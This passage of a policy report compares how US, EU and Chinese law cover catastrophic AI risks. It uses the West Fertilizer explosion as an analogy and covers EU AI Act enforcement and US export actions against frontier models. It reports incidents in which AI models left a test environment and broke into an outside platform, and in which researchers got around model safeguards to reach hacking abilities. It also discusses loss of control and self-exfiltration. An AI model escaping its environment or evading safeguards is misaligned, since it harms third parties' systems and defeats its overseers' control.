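2. The department judged whether the site was high-risk, mainly by asking how much harm a terrorist attack or a theft there could lead to.
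3. A high-risk site assessed its weaknesses and wrote a security plan.
4. The department inspected the site and approved the plan if it was adequate.

For ordinary ammonium nitrate fertiliser, DHS was concerned about theft by someone who wanted to make a bomb. Its 2,000-pound threshold counted only fertiliser in transportable containers, so it excluded a loose heap in a wooden bin, which is hard to steal but dangerous in a fire. DHS considered an explosion on site only for a different grade of ammonium nitrate that contains more combustible material.

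The company had never reported to DHS, and the sources disagree about whether it should have. CSB says it should have, because it held up to 60 times the threshold quantity, but that calculation appears to include the loose fertiliser in the bins. DHS officials told GAO they could not be certain, because they had not visited the site after the explosion and did not know how the company had stored its stock. GAO's account is the safer one. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Fertilizers*, written for Congress in July 2013, says the company should have reported the ammonium nitrate or the ammonia to DHS. It adds that a report might not have changed much, because DHS said the site might not have ranked as high-risk even then.

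Texas officials knew about the fertiliser. A federal law of 1986 requires many sites to send inventories of hazardous chemicals to state and local authorities for emergency planning, and in 2012 the company reported 270 tons of ammonium nitrate. States did not routinely pass these inventories to federal agencies. DHS did not share its own data with OSHA either, although its officials knew of nothing that prevented it. GAO compared two Texas lists with the DHS list and found 189 sites that had reported ammonium nitrate, only 17 of which were on all three lists.

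The inventory also did not require anyone in West to prepare for an emergency. The 1986 law requires local emergency plans for sites with "extremely hazardous" substances, a category that includes ammonia but not ammonium nitrate. The fire department had never held a drill at the site.

### What other countries required

GAO also asked officials in Canada, France, Germany and Britain how they regulated ammonium nitrate. All four countries required anyone holding more than a set quantity to assess the risk of an accident and plan for it. The three European countries did so partly under the Seveso Directive, the European Union's law on major industrial accidents.

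The directive is named after the Italian town of Seveso, where an accident in 1976 exposed thousands of people to dioxin, a toxic chemical. The first version dates from 1982 and was replaced in 1996 and again in 2012. Like the American accident rules, it covers listed substances above set thresholds, but its list includes ammonium nitrate. Operators above a lower threshold must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. Above a higher threshold, they must also submit a safety report showing that they have identified the possible accidents and taken measures against them. Governments must inspect the sites and keep appropriate distances between them and housing. West had no zoning rules when the company opened there in 1962, surrounded by fields, and the town later grew towards it.

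The thresholds for ordinary fertiliser are high, as the table shows. The last column uses the 270 tons the company reported in 2012, which is more than it held on the day of the explosion.

| Where | Quantity (US tons) | Duty | Would 270 tons trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 22 | Analyse the risks and prepare an emergency plan | Yes |
| Britain | 28, for certain types | Notify the safety and fire authorities | Yes |
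| France | 276 | Notify the local authorities | No |
| Britain | 1,102 | Get permission from the local planning authority | No |
| EU (Seveso) | 1,378 | Notify the authorities and write an accident prevention policy | No |
| EU (Seveso) | 5,512 | Submit a full safety report | No |

A site like the one in West would therefore have fallen well below the Seveso thresholds for ordinary fertiliser. Canada's rule would have applied, and some national storage rules stricter than the American one might have too. Since 2010, France has told operators not to store the fertiliser in structures with wooden walls, and Germany requires barriers of brick, concrete or similar material between some types of the fertiliser and anything combustible. GAO did not check the foreign laws independently, and it chose the countries partly because experts recommended them, so their rules are probably better than average.

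The European rules have also failed. In 2001, 19 years after the EU began to regulate ammonium nitrate fertiliser, an explosion at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse killed 30 people. It involved between 22 and 132 tons, a range that includes the amount that detonated in West. The EU responded in 2003 by changing the directive's categories and thresholds for ammonium nitrate. Governments have also missed inspections. In 2011 they inspected only 66 per cent of the Seveso sites due a visit every year, although they inspected 43 per cent of those due a visit every three years, which was enough to keep to that schedule.

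### Which of these failures came from framing?

The clearest case is the DHS threshold. Officials worried about theft have good reason to exclude fertiliser that nobody can easily carry away, but the resulting rule did not cover the heap most likely to explode. Four months after the Board's report, federal investigators said they had eliminated every accidental and natural cause they could test. Even if the fire was arson, a rule designed to prevent theft does little to stop someone from setting a fire.

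The security-based framing also made accident prevention harder in Texas. After the explosion, the state fire marshal published an online map showing roughly where large stocks of ammonium nitrate were. By late 2016, the Center for Public Integrity reports, the state's attorneys general had ruled that the locations must stay secret, under a law against releasing information that could help someone build a weapon. Another Texas agency went on publishing the addresses of fertiliser sellers. The Oklahoma City bombers had in any case bought their fertiliser under a false name. Congress authorised DHS to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate in 2007, but the department had not finished the rule at the time of the West explosion.

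EPA wrote its rule under the Clean Air Act, whose framing of hazard fit ammonium nitrate poorly but did not rule it out. The Act defines an accidental release as an unanticipated emission into the air. People generally took this to mean a gas or a liquid, and CSB had to argue at some length that a blast wave is an emission. But EPA had itself used blast waves to set its threshold for high explosives.

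The other failures had little to do with framing. The United States already had an accident-based approach, since OSHA and EPA both had rules to prevent industrial accidents. But OSHA left a qualifying chemical off its list and interpreted an exemption too broadly. The company ignored the storage rule, agencies did not share their data, and inspectors rarely visited. A better account of the danger would not have corrected any of these failures. Similarly, an AI law that identifies the right risk can still fail if it relies on developers to report that risk to an agency that never inspects them.

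The evidence that the existing storage rule was good enough is weak. CSB found no evidence that ammonium nitrate had ever detonated at an American site that complied with the rule, but nobody knows how many sites complied. CSB also thought the explosion might have happened even if the company had treated its bins, because treated wood still burns.

### What the agencies did next

In January 2016 the Board recommended that EPA add ammonium nitrate fertiliser to its list. The Board also recommended that OSHA either add the fertiliser to its own list or rewrite the storage rule to ban combustible materials in new buildings and require sprinklers.

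OSHA issued guidance to its inspectors in 2014, and in 2015 it narrowed the retail exemption so that businesses like West Fertilizer would no longer qualify. Two trade associations sued, arguing that the change needed a formal rulemaking. They won, and OSHA backed down. The same associations promoted a voluntary inspection scheme, ResponsibleAg, as a better alternative to broad new requirements. By early 2020, it had registered 94 sites with ammonium nitrate and certified 34. At that time, 585 sites held enough of the chemical to fall under DHS oversight.

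EPA revised its accident rule in January 2017 but did not add ammonium nitrate, reasoning that OSHA and DHS rules already covered its storage and handling. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2019) records that EPA planned no immediate action, and that the Board judged this response unacceptable, closed the recommendation and decided to draft a petition. EPA revised the rule again in 2024, still without adding the chemical.

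Congress let the legal authority for DHS's chemical security programme expire in July 2023, so the department could no longer require reports or security plans. Congress does not appear to have restored it. In September 2026, GAO's *Chemical Security* recommended that DHS offer chemical sites voluntary vetting of their staff for terrorist ties, which the programme had required at high-risk sites. If the programme is still suspended, one of the two sets of rules that EPA cited to justify leaving ammonium nitrate off the list is no longer in force.

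## Which AI dangers does rights-based law pick out?

American accident rules missed ammonium nitrate because it was on neither agency's list of dangerous chemicals. The European Union's AI Act also relies on lists, but mostly lists of uses. A developer whose product has no listed use has few duties under the use-based rules, however much harm the product could do if misused. During the negotiations, EU lawmakers added separate rules for the most capable models, and those rules provide nearly all of the Act's coverage of catastrophic risk.

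### Banned practices and high-risk uses

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while promoting AI across the EU's single market. It entered into force in August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. It does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Article 5 bans ten practices. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, including those on social scoring, on exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, and on inferring employees' emotions at work. The other two, on AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that Article 5 prohibits practices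 and not the technology. An employer may not monitor call-centre staff with software that infers emotions from faces, but a market research company may use the same software on volunteers if it meets the Act's other conditions.

High-risk systems are legal, but their developers must manage the risks, check the training data, keep records, and design each system so that a person can oversee and stop it. Some of these systems are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Others have a listed use in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

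For these listed uses, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the developer describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents.

### A hiring tool and a pathogen

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Filtering applications is a listed employment use, so the software is high-risk. Once the rules apply in December 2027, the company will have to examine its data for bias and register the system in an EU database before selling it. Employers will have to tell applicants that they use it, and a rejected applicant will be able to ask what part it played in the decision.

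Another company sells a general assistant that answers questions and writes code, but can also help a skilled user make a virus more transmissible. That ability does not make it high-risk, because its intended purpose is everyday office work, the company's terms of use forbid weapons research, and the eight areas do not include biology. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to consider foreseeable misuse, but such misuse cannot make a system high-risk. Under the use-based rules, the company's main duty is to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

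The assistant could do far more harm than the hiring tool, but unlike the hiring tool, it has no definite use or identifiable victims until someone misuses it.

The European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list without new legislation, within limits explained in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). A new use must fall in one of the list's eight areas and pose at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. The risk must also be "demonstrable", and the Commission looked for evidence in consultations and in databases of past AI incidents. This method favours harms that are already happening. Adding a ninth area would need new legislation, and the Commission does not have to review the areas until August 2028.

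During this review, one member state suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other EU laws covered the danger well enough and flagged the idea for further monitoring. Most participating governments saw no need to change either list, mainly because enforcement had not yet begun.

Unlike the high-risk list, the new ban on sexual images covers more than systems intended to produce them. It also covers any system that lacks adequate safeguards and for which producing such images is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The developer of a general image generator can therefore break the law without intending that use. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for pathogen design, so the gap in the use-based rules comes more from which subjects lawmakers chose than from limits on how rules can be written.

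### The Act as product-safety law

Much of the Act's structure comes from the EU's product-safety rules, which also cover toys and lifts. The developer of a high-risk system assesses whether it meets the requirements, in some cases with an outside body. If it does, the developer attaches the CE mark and may sell the system throughout the EU. Market surveillance authorities, which remove unsafe products from sale, can order a system to be corrected or recalled.

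Product law mostly applies from the moment a product reaches the market. This works for a lift, which poses no danger while it is being designed, but less well for an AI model that could cause harm while its developer is still testing it.

Product law also depends on harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The standards for AI are late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported in summer 2026 that work on them was continuing, and no harmonised standard for the most capable models appears to exist yet.

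### Rules for the most capable models

Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* points out that the Commission's 2021 proposal did not cover general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations. A year later, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of such models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, but negotiators agreed on binding duties in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and respect copyright, and developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties.

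The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is based on what a model can do, regardless of its intended purpose, and it protects the public as a whole, so it fits the rights-based framing only loosely.

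Under Article 51, a model is presumed to fall into this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence, much as a chemical company does under REACH. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its test results, number of users or access to tools. The rules also cover open-source models.

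Article 55 gives developers of these models four duties:

- Evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release and use.
- Record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

Recital 110 in the preamble to the EU AI Act lists easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and unintended problems of control. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties of their own. The binding text, including Article 55, covers these dangers only through the general phrase "systemic risks", so developers need another document that specifies what to test for.

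### The Code of Practice

That document is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including making weapons much easier to develop or more destructive.
- Loss of control over a model.
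- Cyber offence, meaning help with large and sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Before releasing a model, a signatory tests it for these risks and compares the results with limits it set in advance. It then sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory has promised not to go ahead. The weakness is that each company writes its own limits, and the AI Office has to notice if they are too generous.

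The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act, and no Chinese developer was on the list. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that most of the relevant developers have signed.

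A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55. Until a harmonised standard exists, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with those in the Code, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information than signatories do.

The Code also has less legal force than it could have had. The original Act let the Commission approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU, but the July 2026 amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed that power. The preamble to the amendments says that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies.

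### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can act in several steps:

1. It talks to the developer informally, which it calls its first choice.
2. It requests documents and information.
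3. It demands access to the model and evaluates it, or appoints experts to do so.
4. It requests that the developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
5. It fines a developer that breaks the rules or refuses such a request.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage therefore sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

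The AI Office used the second of these powers almost at once. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Borak (2026) reported for the news service MLex that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, which covered safety, security and training methods.

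On 11 September, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, a Commission spokesman told developers to get their models under control and said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. By early December, the Commission appears to have neither fined a developer nor ordered a recall.

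One of those incidents shows how much the AI Office depends on companies to report them. In July, two OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

The duty to report serious incidents already applied, but it is unclear whether this incident qualified. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A break-in that causes none of these falls outside the definition, even if it is early evidence of loss of control. The Code comes closer to covering such a break-in, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity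 breaches that involve a model, including a model copying itself out of the developer's systems.

The AI Office is also small for its task. Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and Stan (2026) counts 36 in the unit that evaluates models (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The amendments of July 2026 entitle the office to "adequate resources" but set no staff number.

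### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. It postponed the rules for the eight listed areas from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Parliament and Council explained that neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their point of contact, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026.

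The delay lasts longer for products already on sale. A company that starts selling a hiring tool before December 2027 does not have to meet the new requirements until it significantly changes the tool's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The Omnibus also weakened or removed some duties. Companies that use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff understand it sufficiently. They only have to take measures to support that understanding. A developer whose system has a listed use but poses no significant risk must still register it but can provide less information than before. AI in machinery now falls mainly under the EU's machinery law, a small move towards the sectoral framing.

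The amendments left the systemic-risk threshold, Article 55 and the Commission's powers over models unchanged. They also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For those systems, the office can inspect premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. In December 2026 the EU therefore has enforceable rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models, while a job applicant must wait another year for most of the protections against a biased hiring tool. One would expect the opposite order from a law with a rights-based framing.

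### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has 46 member states. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, the first binding treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate it. Five were Latin American and none was African, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

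The treaty's framing is more purely rights-based than the AI Act's. It requires governments to identify, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must also provide remedies for violations and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The treaty doesn't mention loss of control or the possibility that AI could help people build weapons, and it has no equivalent of the EU's rules on systemic risk.

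A government could still read the treaty broadly, since an epidemic violates the right to life on a huge scale. The European Court of Human Rights has applied that right to industrial hazards. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion that killed 39 people at an Istanbul rubbish tip. The court ruled against Turkey because the authorities had ignored an expert warning two years earlier. A well-documented warning about an AI model might create a similar duty to act.

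But the exceptions in the AI treaty would greatly limit such an argument. Governments can exclude activities that protect national security. The treaty generally does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. Each government may choose whether to apply the treaty's main obligations to private companies or take other appropriate measures. The treaty itself imposes no duties on developers, and no international authority could stop one.

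### The case for starting from rights

The strongest argument for the rights-based framing is that it deals with harms that are already happening. The Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Families fell into debt, and some lost custody of their children. Officials worried only about terrorists or AI models escaping human control would have had no reason to examine that system.

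Rights also give particular people a reason to enforce the law. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination can complain, ask for an explanation and bring a case under existing equality law, so the authorities do not have to find every violation themselves. The AI Act itself provides for complaints and explanations but creates no right to compensation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also describes a confidential channel that the AI Office has opened for people who work with AI developers. For catastrophic risks, this channel may be more useful than a complaints procedure, because employees can know about a dangerous model before it has harmed anyone.

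The framing works poorly when a danger has no victim yet, because nobody can complain about an epidemic before it starts and a complaint afterwards would do little good. Rights-based rules also tend to require safeguards where a system makes decisions about people. For example, the Act requires a hiring tool to have a stop button or something similar. It has no equivalent requirement for frontier models, so their developers have to infer one from their general duty to mitigate systemic risks.

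Other governments also prefer to regulate uses. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that prohibitions concerned what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. The paper also reports the analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcing the AI Act against frontier developers is politically fragile. The Commission's record since August neither confirms nor refutes this, because requesting information is much less confrontational than recalling an American company's main product.

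### How the EU rates on the coverage scale

If graded only on its use-based rules, the EU would get the lowest grade for all four catastrophic risks. Its systemic-risk rules raise the grade for models on the EU market that exceed the compute threshold or that the Commission has designated.

| Risk | Where EU documents name it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons uplift | Recital 110 and the Code | Binding duty with an authority able to stop the activity |
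| Loss of control | Recital 110 and the Code | Binding duty with an authority able to stop the activity |
| Offensive cyber capability | Recital 110 and the Code | Binding duty with an authority able to stop the activity |
| Concentration of power | The Code, as an example of a further risk to consider | Named in advice only |

The three top grades depend on reading "systemic risks" in Article 55 to include the dangers listed in the recital. That reading is well founded, but no court has tested it. The grades also depend on counting a request backed by a fine as a power to stop something. That power mainly concerns a model's availability on the market, and the Act does not expressly allow the AI Office to halt a training run. It is less certain whether the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally, and many specialised biological models fall below the threshold.

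Withdrawal also works much better for models that a company runs on its own servers than for models it has published for download. The company can switch off European access to a hosted model within hours, but a recall does not remove the copies of a published model that people already have.

Concentration of power gets a lower grade because neither Article 55 nor Recital 110 names it. A developer could treat it as a systemic risk to society as a whole, but it is not among the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess.

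## Which AI dangers does security-based law pick out?

In its first four months of enforcement, the European Commission asked AI developers for documents and warned that it could recall a model. By contrast, the US Commerce Department took two models out of use in one evening by sending a letter about exports, on the legal ground that foreign military intelligence services might obtain the models. This is a clear example of the security-based framing, in which the danger is a hostile actor obtaining a dangerous technology and officials are responsible for preventing it.

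China's AI rules also start from threats to the state, but Chinese regulators have worried mainly about what AI systems tell the public.

### Voluntary review under the June 2026 order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. President Trump had promised to free AI from burdensome regulation, but on 2 June signed an order on the most capable models, printed as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It provides for a review in three steps:

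1. Several agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

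Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order expressly rules out reading it as authority for a licensing system.

The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but wrote mediocre hacking tools would not qualify. The order's stated aims are to harden computer systems against "external threats" and to protect American technology from theft by adversaries. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack.

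Security-based law can also cover loss of human control over AI, as President Biden's 2023 order did. That order relied on a national defence statute to make developers report the results of their safety tests. It defined the models it covered by three dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and the 2026 order left out loss of control.

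Officials reportedly finished the details of the voluntary review in early August but did not publish them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists what outsiders still could not find out in October, including which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework itself, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Lawyers disagreed about the order from the start. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it contained the basic structure of a workable regime and should have been mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

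### How an export letter withdrew two models

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. The department uses such letters to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It can do this without first publishing a rule or consulting anyone.

This letter covered Mythos 5 and its public-facing counterpart, Fable 5. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports traced the letter to a warning from another American company. Researchers had found a way around the safeguards and could use the models' full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code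 to exploit them.

The letter left American citizens free to use the models, but Anthropic had no way to exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality, an American criminal who knew the trick could have kept using the trick.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving either model. The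 department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis for the letter was weak. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers, and only the answer crosses the border. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export control. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

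The department relied on the concept of a "deemed export" to cover foreigners inside the United States. An American engineer who hands controlled source code to a Russian colleague in California has legally exported it to Russia. But the concept applies only to a release of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who chats with a model receives neither.

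The department's best reply is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models this way. If a rival can reproduce the model from enough answers, then access to the answers is a slow form of access to the technology. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing models to software. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the export rules expressly do not treat showing that version to a foreigner as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the rules should treat laborious copying of models differently.

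The letter's scope also did not match the rule it cited. The rule concerns military intelligence services in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied it to every foreign person in the world. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the department had in mind. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

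Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never have to settle the question in this case.

### Which models are too dangerous?

No public legal test answers this for the United States. Officials have acted in three ways, each with its own test or none.

| Action | Test | Who applies it | Consequence |
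|---|---|---|---|
| Designation under the June order | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | Director of the NSA | The developer may offer early access |
| Export letter | "Unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia | Commerce Department | The developer needs a licence for foreign users |
| Request to hold back a release or a line of research | None published | White House, NSA or other officials | None stated |

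The export test comes closest to a legal standard, but it depends on who might obtain a model. A moderately dangerous model would fail if Chinese military intelligence was likely to use it, while a very dangerous one would pass if no foreign spy could reach it. Neither the export test nor the cyber threshold requires anyone to estimate how many people a model could kill.

The informal requests may matter most. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, argues that a company that has just watched a competitor lose its main product will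 treat any request as an order. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei does not name these models or say which tests they failed.

It seems fair to call this a licensing system given the incentives it creates, but the term is too generous as a description of the law, because a licensing statute would give a refused applicant reasons, a deadline and probably an appeal. Conner accepts that the government needs some power to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that officials could use the same secret discretion for other ends. For example, they could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out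 the Democratic one. The administration has also fought Anthropic in court since early 2026 over its attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, so outsiders can't easily tell caution from retaliation.

### The request to pause cryptography research

Officials and AI companies had also been talking privately about encryption research since the summer, according to press reports from early December 2026. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the first account, from The New York Times. The Times reported that in the preceding weeks the NSA had asked both companies to stop work on breaking encryption and to leave any further research to a small team that coordinated with the agency. As of 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this.

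Two days later, VandeHei reported the motive. At least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, had told the government that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had agreed to pause.

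In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to reveal and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. The statement does not mention a request or a pause.

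In the statement, the companies also politely disagree with the reported request, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Which side is right depends mostly on how close those adversaries are. If foreign laboratories are years behind and would catch up mainly by theft, a pause removes what they would steal. If they are months behind and working independently, a pause delays defenders with little benefit. The public evidence is inconclusive. *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the agency was still considering limits.

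No statute appears to require a company to tell the government that its model has weakened encryption, or to stop when asked. The companies told the government voluntarily, but it is unclear whether they stopped when asked.

### Chinese law and public opinion

China has far more binding AI rules than the US federal government. It built them one technology at a time, through regulations led by the Cyberspace Administration, the body that also supervises online content:

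- The 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms require companies to file these algorithms with the regulator and forbid them to manipulate public opinion.
- The 2023 provisions on "deep synthesis", meaning synthetic media such as deepfakes, require companies to verify users' real names and label the results.
- The 2023 interim measures on generative AI require security assessments for services able to influence public opinion, and content in line with "core socialist values".
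- The 2025 labelling measures require both a visible and a hidden label on AI-generated content.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, observe that these rules classify a system's risk mainly by its capacity to shape political discourse, and much less by its harm to individual rights. Such rules treat a chatbot that tells millions of people about a banned protest as a serious risk, even if its answers about chemistry are harmless.

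A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first complete the assessment and filing, and regulators can order it to suspend the service if it breaks the rules. Local authorities have acted against unfiled services, according to Sun's University of Turku series. But the generative AI measures expressly exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. So a laboratory could train a model that resisted correction and run it internally for a year without coming under the measures.

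Two newer texts go a little further. The October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, brought AI into a national statute for the first time. It commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk assessment, but does not tell developers what to test for. In April 2026, ten departments issued a trial guideline under which AI organisations must set up ethics committees. Some systems also need an expert review organised by the government, including those that can influence public opinion or emotions and those that make autonomous decisions where safety is at stake. This last category is the closest that China's binding rules come to addressing loss of control. It would cover software that runs a chemical plant unsupervised, but it is less clear whether it would cover a general model whose developer never meant it to act alone.

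Sun suggests that China's incremental method may leave gaps when new applications appear before rules for them exist. This is a weakness for catastrophic risks, since the first serious case could happen before a rule is in place. But the method has an advantage over the EU's, because departments can issue a new measure without reopening a large statute.

### Two meanings of "loss of control"

Chinese officials name the catastrophic risks in a non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Chinese technical bodies published it in September 2025 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. The framework uses the phrase "loss of control" for two different dangers.

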